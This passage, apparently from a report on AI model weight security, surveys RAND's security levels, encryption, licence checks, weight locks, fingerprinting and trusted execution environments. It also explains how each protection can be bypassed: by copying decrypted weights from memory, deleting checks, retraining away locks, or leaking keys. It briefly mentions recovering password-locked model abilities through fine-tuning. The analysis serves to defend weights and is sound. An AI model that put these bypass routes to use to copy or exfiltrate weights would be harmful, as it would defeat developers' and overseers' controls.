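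Limits on outbound network traffic work best against intruders who come in over the network. They don't stop a person from walking out with a disk, so they also need guards, searches and a ban on personal devices. If the bank itself is the thief, it can bypass the limits by plugging in a faster connection, because it owns the building and cables.

### Many sites and shared software

For n independent sites that each have a yearly risk p of losing their copy, the chance of at least one loss is

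1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each site has a 1% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% a year for ten sites and 63% for a hundred. Over five years, ten sites have about a 40% chance of a leak. To keep the yearly risk across 100 sites down to 1%, the developer would have to reduce the risk at each to about 0.01%, or one loss in 10,000 years, a rate too low for anyone to measure from existing experience with such sites.

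The formula assumes that break-ins at different sites are independent. But a developer would probably install much the same operating system, chip drivers and model-serving program everywhere, so a flaw in any of them would exist at every site. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used one flaw in Windows to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Attackers may also keep such a flaw secret for a long time. RAND cites its own earlier research, which found a median of five years between an exploit developer discovering a flaw and an outside party discovering it.

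Let q be the yearly chance that somebody uses a shared flaw to take the weights. The chance of at least one loss in a year is then 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ. If a developer has cut the yearly risk at each of its 100 sites (n) to 0.01% (p), and q is 2%, its total risk is about 3%. Further spending on guards and vetting could never bring that total below 2%.

Shared flaws can also make the formula too pessimistic. If the entire 1% risk at each site came from one common flaw, the chance of losing the weights would stay at 1% whether there were ten sites or a hundred. The attacker would get in everywhere or nowhere, and a hundred stolen copies of the same model are worth little more than one. A developer therefore gains nothing by giving every site different software. Variety would protect some sites from any particular flaw, but a thief needs only one copy and would have more kinds of software to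 search for weaknesses. Several different defences in front of each copy would work better. RAND asks for two independent layers at its third security level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed.

A flaw shared by several sites can also defeat limits on outbound data. If each site may send out 50 gigabytes a year, an attacker who uses the flaw to enter five of them can take a different fifth of the 250-gigabyte copy from each and join the pieces.

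### RAND's five levels and the 2026 plan

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common way to describe how well a company protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels based on the strength of the attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
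|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encrypted weights and a log of who reached them |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, and a check on all copies |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Several approvals for each full copy |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outbound data, and weights decrypted only inside a TEE |
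| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production use |

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed most about the last two. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. RAND concluded at the time that nobody could yet achieve Level 5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

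Several of RAND's 2024 requirements are hard to meet when models are held at other organisations' sites, although RAND did consider customers' premises. Its third security level forbids giving any outside service access to the weights or keeping them on machines shared with other organisations, as cloud companies commonly do. The fourth requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware, and RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could meet it. A developer that sells through many ordinary cloud regions would have to negotiate special arrangements or accept weaker security.

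RAND said its 2024 levels were guidance, not a complete standard or a basis for checking compliance. Its more specific plan for Level 3, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026), sets out 262 controls against 31 attack routes that RAND judges highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from the US government's standard catalogue, NIST Special Publication 800-53, which many security teams and auditors already know. A company can introduce them in stages, which RAND expects to take six to twelve months. The plan is designed to defend against organised crime and insiders, so a company that completed it could still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service that made stealing them a priority.

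### What Anthropic says about its partners

Anthropic states in its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, that it protects its models with two-party controls, checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Companies that store, process or host its data or infrastructure must maintain a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications.

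Plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 are more detailed about its own staff. Nobody would have permanent high-level access to the weights. An employee who needed high-level access would have to give a reason, get approval and confirm the request with a hardware device. The access would be temporary, with the fewest possible permissions. Anthropic called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

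While the 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy was in force, a public argument arose over whether such protection extended to partners' buildings. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Claude, the first two in many regions, and inferred that the weights must be in many of those companies' ordinary data centres. The policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, but Habryka argued that a senior executive at a cloud company could give such a team nearly unlimited physical access to the machines.

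Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, replied that the company applied the same standard in cloud environments as elsewhere and had made no exceptions. His colleague Holden Karnofsky said instead that the policy didn't cover this threat. The policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders with access to systems that process model weights, and Karnofsky took this to include people at partner companies. Habryka replied that nearly everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading enlarged the excluded group from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, but acknowledged that he did not know why the policy was worded that way.

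Both men thought such a theft unlikely. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three cloud companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and Karnofsky doubted that their executives would support one at all. Their disagreement depended on the distinction between people allowed to read the weights and people able to reach the machine that holds them. A contract or an audit can keep the first group small, but the second includes whoever runs the building. On an ordinary server, an administrator in that second group can copy the decrypted weights from memory. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but changing a policy's wording cannot remove that ability.

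## Software locks: encrypted files, licence checks and weights that need a key

A developer that cannot keep every administrator away from its weights can try to make stolen copies useless. It can encrypt the file, add a program that checks for permission before the model starts, or alter the weights so the model gives bad answers without a secret key. These software locks work well against a thief who has only the files, but offer little protection against an administrator who runs the model with a valid key.

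### Encrypting the file

The most basic measure is to encrypt the server's disk, so that a thief who removes it can't read the files. But the server unlocks the disk when it starts, and anyone logged in with enough rights can then copy the files. Encrypting the model file itself protects the weights better, because every copy is unreadable without the key.

Encrypting a whole weight file causes problems for large models, because the programs that run them fetch weights piece by piece using an index at the start of the file, and the encryption hides that index. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by modifying Safetensors, a widely used format for model files. In Safetensors, the index is a header that lists the shape and position of every tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix). CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor separately.

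Each tensor gets its own random key. A master key encrypts these keys, and the file's header stores the encrypted keys, the access rules and the master key's address, such as a key broker. The developer signs the header so that any change to the rules can be detected. When a site opens the file, the loading program checks the signature and the rules meant for the local machine. It then sends the header and a description of the machine to the broker, which applies further rules before releasing the master key.

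Encrypted models take longer to load. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, an encrypted model with 32 billion weights took 108 seconds to load instead of 21 in one common program, and 112 instead of 8 in another. Once loaded, it produced text at practically the same speed as the unencrypted version. Most of the delay came from copying data in memory, which better programming could reduce. For a sample tensor, decryption took about 13% of the loading time.

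### What an administrator can still do

CryptoTensors protects the weights from someone who has the whole file but no key. An administrator at a bank that lawfully runs the model poses a different threat, because they may have access to the key. Zhu and colleagues assume a trustworthy key broker and leave key distribution outside their design.

The loading program decrypts each tensor when the model first uses it and keeps the decrypted version in ordinary memory, where the administrator can copy it. An authorised user can remove the lock even more easily by loading the model and saving it again, because the CryptoTensors library writes an unencrypted file unless the user asks for encryption.

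The access rules have a similar weakness. A program on the administrator's own machine enforces the local rules, and the administrator can replace it with a version that skips the check. The broker's rules are harder to evade because the broker runs elsewhere, but it relies on the description of the machine that it receives, and an altered loading program can send a false one unless hardware signs it. A site that receives the master key once can also save it and open the same file a year later without requesting the key again.

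A developer could keep the weights encrypted even while the model runs by using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted data. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, put the resulting slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which a model of about 100 million weights, tiny by current standards, took several minutes for a single pass, which produces one token.

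### Licence checks, end dates and obfuscation

Commercial software often comes with a licence check. At startup the program sends a licence key and some details of the machine to the developer's server, and it continues only if the server approves. The developer can also issue a signed permission with an end date, which the program compares with the computer's clock. This works without a connection, but the customer's administrator could set the clock back to keep using the program after the end date.

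*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) discusses software locks as part of a broader plan to let people use a model without being able to alter or rebuild it. Shevlane argues that a developer has to restrict what users do with a model and also stop them from removing the restrictions. Both are feasible when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because users never touch the code or the weights. Shevlane calls doing the same on the user's hardware "an uphill struggle". Licence keys could limit who runs a local copy, and end dates could withdraw access, but both would be less secure than their cloud equivalents, and the developer could not monitor how people used the model. Shevlane still sees a need for local locks in cases such as self-driving cars, which cannot rely on a connection.

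Cheng and colleagues show in one line why the check is so weak. Let M(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and p a permission signed by the owner. The locked program computes

M_locked(x, p) = M(x) if p is valid for x, and nothing otherwise.

The program still contains the complete model M. Somebody who can read the program can find the test, delete it and keep M. They may not need to edit the program at all, because they can load the weights into a different one that has no test. Microsoft researchers had this problem with the chatbot DialoGPT. Worried about offensive output, they published the weights without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Shevlane recounts that determined users could find substitutes for that code online and get the full chatbot.

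Obfuscation makes the test harder to find. The developer mixes the test into the rest of the program, gives everything meaningless names, adds dead code and false branches, and delivers only machine code. This slows the model very little and keeps out people with modest skills, but Cheng and colleagues write that a dedicated team will eventually break it. Even an obfuscated program must also give the processor weights it can multiply, so an attacker can ignore the code and look for large blocks of numbers in memory.

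Licence checks are still somewhat useful with honest customers. A bank that starts the model on more machines than it has paid for gets an error message and can continue only by deliberately breaking the lock, which makes the developer's case easier in court. Safety filters supplied alongside a model have the same limitation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such external safeguards as valuable but trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model.

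### Weights that need a secret

Users can get around a licence check by deleting it, because the weights work just as well without it. Researchers have therefore tried to build the lock into the weights, so that the model computes wrong results unless the user supplies a secret.

Fan and colleagues introduced an early version, the passport layer, in 2019. It scales and shifts the numbers passing through a network by amounts that depend on a secret set of values, called the passport. With the wrong passport, the amounts are wrong and accuracy falls. Other early schemes trained a model only on images scrambled with a secret key, so that it failed on normal ones. Both approaches required the developer to train the model with the secret in place, and changing the key for the scrambled images meant training the model again.

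Later schemes lock a finished model by changing a small share of its weights and keeping the original values secret. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent one called ADALOC, short for "adaptable lock". ADALOC removes large weights because a network's accuracy depends heavily on a small share of its weights, usually the largest. Engineers already use this fact to shrink models by deleting small weights, a process called pruning.

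The owner goes through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, the owner adds up the sizes of its weights, ignoring minus signs. A neuron with weights 0.9, −1.1 and 0.6 scores 2.6, and one with 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.4. The owner then selects the top-scoring 5% of neurons in the layer, records the positions and values of their weights, and replaces the values with zeros. The record is the key, which Wang and colleagues write as

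κ = {(i, vᵢ) : i ∈ S},

where S is the set of positions and vᵢ the original value at position i. To unlock the model, a user writes the values back. No retraining is necessary at either step, so an owner can lock a model that already exists.

In the tests, removing the key reduced accuracy to almost exactly that of random guessing. An image classifier with 100 classes got 88.88% right with the key and 1.02% without it. BERT, a text model used to sort news stories into four classes, fell from 87.2% to 25.3%.

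Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. If the owner zeroes a share α of the weights in each of L layers, their upper limit on how much the network's outputs can vary is multiplied by (1 − α)ᴸ. An output that hardly varies is useless for telling inputs apart. But for α = 0.05 and 12 layers, the multiplier is 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54, which would not by itself reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

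### Updating a locked model

ADALOC improves on earlier weight locks mainly in how it handles updates. Owners often retrain a model on new data, a step called fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, including those the lock has damaged, and can accidentally repair them.

Under ADALOC, the owner fine-tunes only the weights in the key and leaves the other 95% unchanged. This changes the key's values but not its positions, so the owner sends each site the new values instead of a whole new model. For a terabyte model, that would be about 50 gigabytes. The locked file at the site doesn't change and stays useless without a key.

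Training so few weights works well if they are the right ones. When Wang and colleagues adapted the 100-class image classifier by training only the largest 5% of its weights, it scored 88.88%, slightly better than the 87.35% from training all of them. Training a random 5% gave 28.57%. The results for text were less consistent. On a test of sentiment in social media posts, one model scored 66.2% with key-only training and 74.5% with full training. The paper's conclusion that authorised users lose nothing on any network is therefore too strong.

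To compare ADALOC with three older locks, AdvParams, NNSplitter and CoreLocker, the researchers locked a classifier of handwritten digits and then adapted it to three other image collections. Before the adaptation, the older locks limited users without a key to 10–11% accuracy on the digits. Afterwards, such users got between 76% and 93% right, so the older locks gave almost no protection. ADALOC still limited them to the accuracy of random guessing.

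Routine fine-tuning by the owner removed the older locks, so anybody with similar data could remove them on purpose. ADALOC's low figures come from tests in which the owner deliberately left the other weights untrained, a restriction an attacker would not follow.

### Whether retraining breaks the lock

Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who had the complete locked file, knew the network's design, and fine-tuned the locked model with up to 20% of the original kind of data.

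| Image collection | With the key | Without the key | After the fine-tuning attack | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 kinds of clothing) | 92.60% | 10.01% | 28.3% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 91.26% | 10.00% | 26.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 88.88% | 1.02% | 6.1% | 1% |

The attack recovered a little accuracy, but not enough to make the model worth stealing. It was a weak attack, though. A fifth of CIFAR-10's training set is 10,000 labelled pictures, and the image models in these experiments all began as models that anyone can download. A thief with that many pictures could fine-tune the public model instead of the locked one.

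If an owner starts from a public model and trains only the key, which is 5% of the weights, the other 95% still match the public file. Anyone can copy the missing values from that file and recover the original public model, so the lock protects only what the owner's private training added. A developer that trained its model from scratch and never published an earlier version would not have this weakness.

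The researchers did not test distillation, pruning or inserting extra trainable parts, relying instead on an analysis of the older CoreLocker. They also leave out attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key. The zeros show where the missing weights belong, and an attacker knows from the rule that these were the largest in each layer. The paper repeats an estimate that cracking a multi-layer network could take a supercomputer millions of years. That estimate is for guessing the exact values, but a thief needs only values that make the model work.

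Casper and colleagues conclude that users can undo any safeguard in a downloadable model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to increase the resources this takes. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) proposes doing so by replacing parts of a language model with substitutes that give similar answers but take much more memory and computation to retrain. Anyone with a copy can still run the model, so the method doesn't prevent unauthorised use, though it might slow down someone who wants to retrain a stolen copy.

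### From small classifiers to language models

ADALOC's tests covered only classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. The text models among them, such as BERT, are thousands of times smaller than a leading chatbot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the important weights may be more spread out in models that generate text, which could make the key less stable.

Repairing a general language model may also be easier. Limiting the attacker to 20% of the data makes sense if the model learned from a hospital's private scans. But a chatbot learned most of its abilities from text similar to what anyone can collect from the web, so the attacker would be limited by computing power instead. The published experiments don't show how much computing power it would take to make a damaged trillion-weight model useful again.

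In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a key into language models from the start. The key is a set of instructions for rearranging about 5% of the weights in the file, and contains no weights itself. For example, it might swap an attention head (a unit that relates words in a text to each other) in one layer with a head in another. Anyone can use the file in its public arrangement, and people with the key can switch it to a private one with extra abilities.

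Rearranging a finished model this way would wreck it, so the researchers trained both arrangements together. They then taught the private arrangement new skills by adjusting only the movable weights, while penalising any change in the public arrangement's behaviour. The joint training can require as little as 5% more computation.

In one test, a model of 180 million weights memorised facts about invented people. It recalled all 400 biographies with the key and none without it. A larger version with 650 million weights learned to follow instructions. Its answers beat a reference model's more than 85% of the time with the key and about 15% of the time without it. The paper reports that the lock also resists fine-tuning and attackers who have part of the key. But the larger model is about 4,000 times smaller than Kimi K3, and the locked skills were harmless stand-ins because models this small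 have no dangerous abilities. The lock also has a different purpose from ADALOC's, since it protects only the private skills and leaves a thief without the key with a working general model.

A simpler idea is to train a language model to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. El Feghali and colleagues call this inherently weak, citing 2024 work in which Greenblatt and colleagues restored the hidden abilities by fine-tuning on a few examples, without knowing the password. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) strengthens the idea by also scrambling the numbers inside the model, so a query without a valid key gets only a dummy response.

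*Locket* (2025) locks features without a password, so customers have none to pass on. It is designed for companies that keep the model on their own servers and sell features such as mathematics or coding separately. The server adds a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse questions about features the customer has not bought. Someone holding the model files could still run the model without these weights.

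### Disguised weights and public starting points

Other locks disguise all the weights. They are meant for phones and other devices where the protected part of the processor, the trusted execution environment, is too small and slow to run a language model. The protected part keeps a secret and gives the fast, unprotected chip a disguised version W̃ of each weight matrix W. The fast chip multiplies the input X by W̃, and the protected part uses the secret to turn the result into the correct product, XW.

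Undoing the disguise has to take little computation, because otherwise the protected part could do the whole multiplication itself. Designers therefore use light changes, such as shuffling the columns of the matrix, multiplying each column by a secret number, or adding a simple pattern. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that all of these changes leave much of the columns' structure visible. Many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so an attacker can match the disguised columns to the public originals.

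The researchers rebuilt close substitutes for models protected by several schemes that leading conferences accepted in 2025, using less than 1% of the original amount of task data. Their tests included language models of up to 1.5 billion weights. They propose a stronger disguise but have tested it only against their own existing attack, and they do not claim it is secure in general.

A different attack broke one of those schemes, ArrowCloak, a month earlier. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes how to reconstruct the weights using only the disguised version and the public model, with no queries or training data. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports recovering all of a model's weights from a scheme that reused the same secrets to save time.

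These results make ADALOC's untested cases more worrying. In each broken scheme, the designers had shown that their disguise resisted the obvious attacks, but a specialist then found a different attack that worked, often within a year. Encryption standards are trusted because they have survived many years of such attempts, which no weight lock has yet done.

### Open access with owner control

Cheng and colleagues call the goal of an ideal lock OML, for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". Anyone could download the model and run it on their own machine, but each use would need the owner's permission.

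In their design, the user computes a short code h(x) from the question x and sends it to the owner. The owner uses a secret key k to produce a permission pₓ = σ(h(x), k), where σ is a method of signing. The permission works only for that question. If M is the original model and d measures how much two answers differ, the locked model must satisfy

d(M_locked(x, pₓ), M(x)) ≤ ε₁ with a valid permission, and

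d(M_locked(x, p), M(x)) > ε₂ with an invalid one,

where ε₂ is larger than ε₁. In words, paying users get nearly the original answer and everyone else gets something clearly worse. The lock should also add little computing time. Even an attacker who can read every weight and has seen N authorised answers should be unable to forge a permission for a new question or build a copy that needs no permission.

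No lock can guarantee this against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. Such an attacker could copy the model by distillation. Cheng and colleagues calculate how many answers are enough under simplified assumptions. An attacker can, with probability at least 1 − δ, get the average error down to ε after about

N ≈ C · (D + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers, where D measures the complexity of the family of models and C is a constant. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many answers. The owner would have to stop issuing permissions before a customer reached that number. For a large language model D is enormous, so the formula says little about the practical limit, and it assumes that the attacker can find the best-fitting copy, which may be very hard. But it does show that a perfect lock on the weights would still leave the answers to protect.

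The paper also argues that the lock would be possible with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs. If two programs behave the same, nobody can tell from the scrambled version which one was scrambled. The paper assumes that one of the two programs mixes the check and the model inseparably, which is close to what it needs to prove. The technique is also far too slow for AI models.

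### What fingerprints detect

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues offer for immediate use, detects unreported use of a model but does not block it. Before releasing a model, the owner trains it to give particular responses to a set of secret questions, called fingerprints. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence, puts down a deposit, and agrees to report every use to a central platform. Inspectors then send secret questions to the company's public service. If the service gives the expected response and the platform has no record of that use, the company has broken its licence and loses money.

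A company that leaves a fraction α of its queries unreported has a (1 − α)ⁿ chance of escaping n independent tests. If it hides 10% of its traffic, its chance of escaping 50 tests is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The formula assumes that every fingerprint still works. In the researchers' experiments, roughly half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning. If only 25 of the 50 fingerprints worked, the chance of escape would rise to 0.9²⁵, or about 7%.

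A fingerprint may stop working once it has been used as evidence, because current methods reveal the secret question and response, which the company under investigation can then filter out. Researchers were able to embed about 1,000 fingerprints in a model of 7 billion weights with little loss of quality. If each investigation used 50, that would be enough for 20 investigations. Customers might also try to remove fingerprints by averaging differently marked copies, as with films. Early results suggest that only some fingerprints survive this.

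OML 1.0 therefore suits companies that sell access to the public and have a deposit to lose. Inspectors cannot query a stolen model that an intelligence service runs on an isolated network. Even when a mark works, it only identifies a copy, as in the Mistral leak.

### One user who shares the key

Every scheme that gives the user a key depends on the user to keep it secret. With CryptoTensors, a developer can limit the damage by encrypting each customer's file under a different master key, so that a leaked key opens only one customer's file. This doesn't help if the customer publishes the decrypted weights, which are the same for everyone.

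ADALOC is more exposed because, if all customers hold the same locked file, one of them can unlock every copy by sharing the key. Wang and colleagues recommend changing the key after each update, which protects the new version as long as the leaker doesn't also get the new key. But the 95% of weights outside the key never change, so the leaked key will always unlock the old version. The key's size is only a minor obstacle, since a terabyte model's 50-gigabyte key would take about 11 hours to send over a 10-megabit-per-second connection.

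El Feghali and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker has part of the key to their scheme. An authorised user has the whole key. It contains only positions, so it is far smaller than a set of extra weights and easier to pass on. Authorised users can also query the unlocked model as often as their permission allows and use the answers for distillation.

The developer can remove the temptation by keeping both the key and the decrypted weights inside hardware whose memory the user cannot read.

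## Running the model inside protected hardware

Software locks fail once an administrator can read the decrypted weights in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this, so a bank, for example, can run a developer's model on its own server without giving its staff a normal way to copy the weights. The developer then has to trust the company that made the chip and every program that runs inside the TEE.

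### How the processor keeps administrators out

On servers, a TEE usually protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Several virtual machines can share one physical machine under a program called a hypervisor, and whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read all of them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular), explains that more software cannot fix this, because an administrator who can load code into the operating system can also load code that switches off a software barrier. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP therefore build the barrier into the processor.

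The processor encrypts the protected machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled bytes. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the hardware also detects attempts to alter the encrypted memory, rearrange it or restore an older version.

Debugging tools could also expose a program's data, since they let programmers pause the program and inspect it. A TEE disables them, along with counters and timers that could reveal what the program is doing. This makes a slow service harder to diagnose. When Asad and Grunseid ran NVIDIA's usual performance tool on a protected machine, it started normally but recorded nothing about the work on the AI chips. TEEs often have a debug mode for development, in which an administrator can read everything, so a developer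 must never release its key to a machine in that mode.

### Measurements and signatures

Hidden memory does little for a developer that can't tell which program is in it. The bank could start a TEE with a program that writes the decrypted weights to a disk. To prevent this, the hardware measures the software as it starts by calculating its hash, the same kind of fingerprint that a site uses to check a delivered file.

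SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 256-bit number that begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal. "Hello" with a capital gives one that begins 185f8db3, even though the two inputs differ by only one bit. The function splits its input into blocks and mixes each block into a running result over many rounds, so every input bit affects the whole output. Changing one byte anywhere in a program therefore flips about half the bits of its hash. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different program with the same hash.

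A server starts in stages, from the built-in start-up code to the operating system and then the program that runs the model. Many systems combine the stages into one running measurement:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(component)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Each stage measures the next before handing over control. Software that loads late can add to the record but can't return it to an earlier value, so a malicious program cannot erase the evidence that it was loaded.

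The hardware then signs the result to produce the attestation. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, published in July 2026, describes a private signing key that the company fuses into each chip during manufacture and never exposes to software. Anyone can check the signature against the maker's certificates. The attestation can also carry a temporary public key created inside the TEE. The key broker encrypts the key to the weights with this public key. The encrypted key can then travel safely through the bank's own network because only that TEE can decrypt it.

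An attestation identifies the program that started but does not show that the program is safe. If an attacker later uses a carefully written request to exploit a flaw and take control of the program, the measurement from start-up will still look correct.

### From the disk to the accelerator and back

Large models run on AI accelerators, chips designed to do many multiplications at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Accelerators are separate from the main processor, so the weights have to leave the processor's TEE and cross the server to reach them.

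In NVIDIA's design, an ordinary program, which the bank may control, starts the TEE and passes it the encrypted weights from the bank's disk. The TEE sends the key broker evidence about both the processor and the GPU, receives the key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory. Because the GPU cannot access that memory, the processor encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts them in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them on arrival. An administrator who reads the bounce buffer sees only encrypted data.

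In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this detour limited transfers to about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU because a single processor core does the encryption. At that speed, a terabyte of weights divided among eight GPUs would take at least 13 seconds to load. The weights then stay on the GPUs, so the delay occurs only when the model starts.

Published descriptions differ on whether weights stay encrypted inside the GPU. Asad and Grunseid include GPU memory among the places where they do. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, write that the memory and the calculating units both hold unencrypted data, which is why calculations run at full speed. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes hardware firewalls that block outside access to a protected region of the GPU's memory.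 On this account, protection of the weights in the GPU depends on those firewalls and on the difficulty of physically reaching memory in the same package as the chip.

A user's question takes the same route as the weights, and the answer returns through the bounce buffer to the processor's TEE. The user's software can encrypt the question so that only the TEE can decrypt it, or the site can decrypt it before passing it to the TEE. Both options hide the weights equally well, provided the program in the TEE outputs only answers.

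### Accelerators with and without their own protection

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish accelerators with native protection from those that a designer attaches to a protected processor. One with native protection, such as NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100, isolates its own memory, switches off its debugging features and signs its own attestation. Engineers who worked on the H100 recall in ACM Queue trying a partial version on the previous generation and asking for the full features late in the H100's design. The H100 still relies on a TEE in the main processor to prepare its data.

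A stricter native design would release the key only to the accelerator. The main processor would pass along encrypted files it could not read, so the developer would no longer have to trust it or its software with the weights.

An attached accelerator has no native protection, or the site doesn't use it. Instead, either the processor or hypervisor ensures that only the trusted execution environment (TEE) can communicate with the accelerator, or the designer treats the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. In both designs, data pass from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight". Putting the whole virtual machine inside the boundary also exposes more software to attack. A developer might still accept these weaknesses in order to use accelerators that lack native protection.

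With either type, the developer benefits if the site's staff cannot log in at all, as AWS promises for its Nitro hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such a promise is hard for outsiders to check. The security company NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design in 2023.

### One model across many accelerators

The largest models don't fit on one GPU. NVIDIA's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a server with eight of them has roughly 1.46 terabytes. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of 4-bit weights would just fit, with almost no room for users' conversations. The GPUs in such a server exchange partial results many times for every token, over a fast connection called NVLink.

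Hopper chips don't encrypt the traffic between GPUs. In protected mode, the system isolates its eight GPUs as a group, but someone who tapped the connection between them could read the data. Blackwell chips encrypt this traffic for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's next system, Rubin NVL72, extends the encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs, according to VentureBeat.

A model spread over several servers is harder to protect efficiently. Normally a network card can copy data directly into a GPU's memory, but protected mode blocks this, so the data must go through both servers' main processors and bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid describe the problem but don't measure the slowdown. They expect a newer standard, TDISP, to help by letting a GPU or network card join the TEE directly, but their test system did not yet support it.

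### What the developer must still trust

A TEE removes the bank's administrators from the list of people who can read the weights. Several other parties and components remain on it.

| Trusted part | What a failure could allow |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | A leaked signing key lets an attacker forge attestations and obtain the key to the weights |
| Firmware, the built-in software that controls the chips | A flaw opens the protected memory, or the chip signs a false measurement |
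| Program that loads and runs the model | A bug lets a malicious file or request take control and send the weights out |
| Build process | An attacker adds code while turning the readable source into the finished program |
| Attestation service and key broker | Someone approves the wrong program |
| Encryption methods | A mathematical breakthrough opens encrypted copies stolen years earlier |

Outsiders can inspect only some of these parts. Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, publishes the software for its protected service, but acknowledges in its *Security Model* that some firmware from the chip and cloud companies is closed. An attestation can confirm that this firmware is genuine and which version it is, but customers can't check its code for flaws.

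The program that loads the model is the part of the system the developer can influence most. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping it small and general, so that the same program can run many models and rarely needs to change. It shouldn't contain any secrets, because the bank can read the program file before running it. Most such programs include a programming language, an operating system and third-party libraries, and a flaw in any of these puts the weights at risk. They therefore suggest starting from an empty system and adding only what the program needs.

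RAND recommends trusted execution environments (TEEs) for its two highest security levels, provided that the TEE resists physical attacks, the key is created and stored inside it, and the code is audited and signed in advance. Current products do not fully resist physical attacks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes them from what its design protects against, along with side channels (leaks through timing, power use and similar clues).

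### Why neither side should build the program alone

Even if the developer and the bank have read the loading program's source code and agree that it leaks nothing, somebody must still compile it into a finished file, and whoever does so could secretly add a few lines. If the bank builds the program, the developer can't be sure that it won't copy the weights to a disk, and the bank has the same worry about its customers' data if the developer builds it. The measurement doesn't help, because both sides would have agreed to accept the measurement of the altered program.

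A reproducible build solves this by making compilation produce the same bytes every time. Ordinary builds often don't, because the tools insert the date, process files in varying order, or download the newest version of a library. Once the parties have fixed these details, one side builds and publishes the program. The other builds its own copy from the same source and compares the hashes. If they match, nobody has added anything to the published program. The steps that package the program into a container and then into the file that the TEE starts must also be reproducible.

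If two honest parties use the same compromised compiler, they will produce identical malicious programs, and comparing hashes will not reveal the problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that the build tools for an earlier kind of TEE were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so anyone controlling the network could have replaced them. Comparing hashes also doesn't detect mistakes in the source code.

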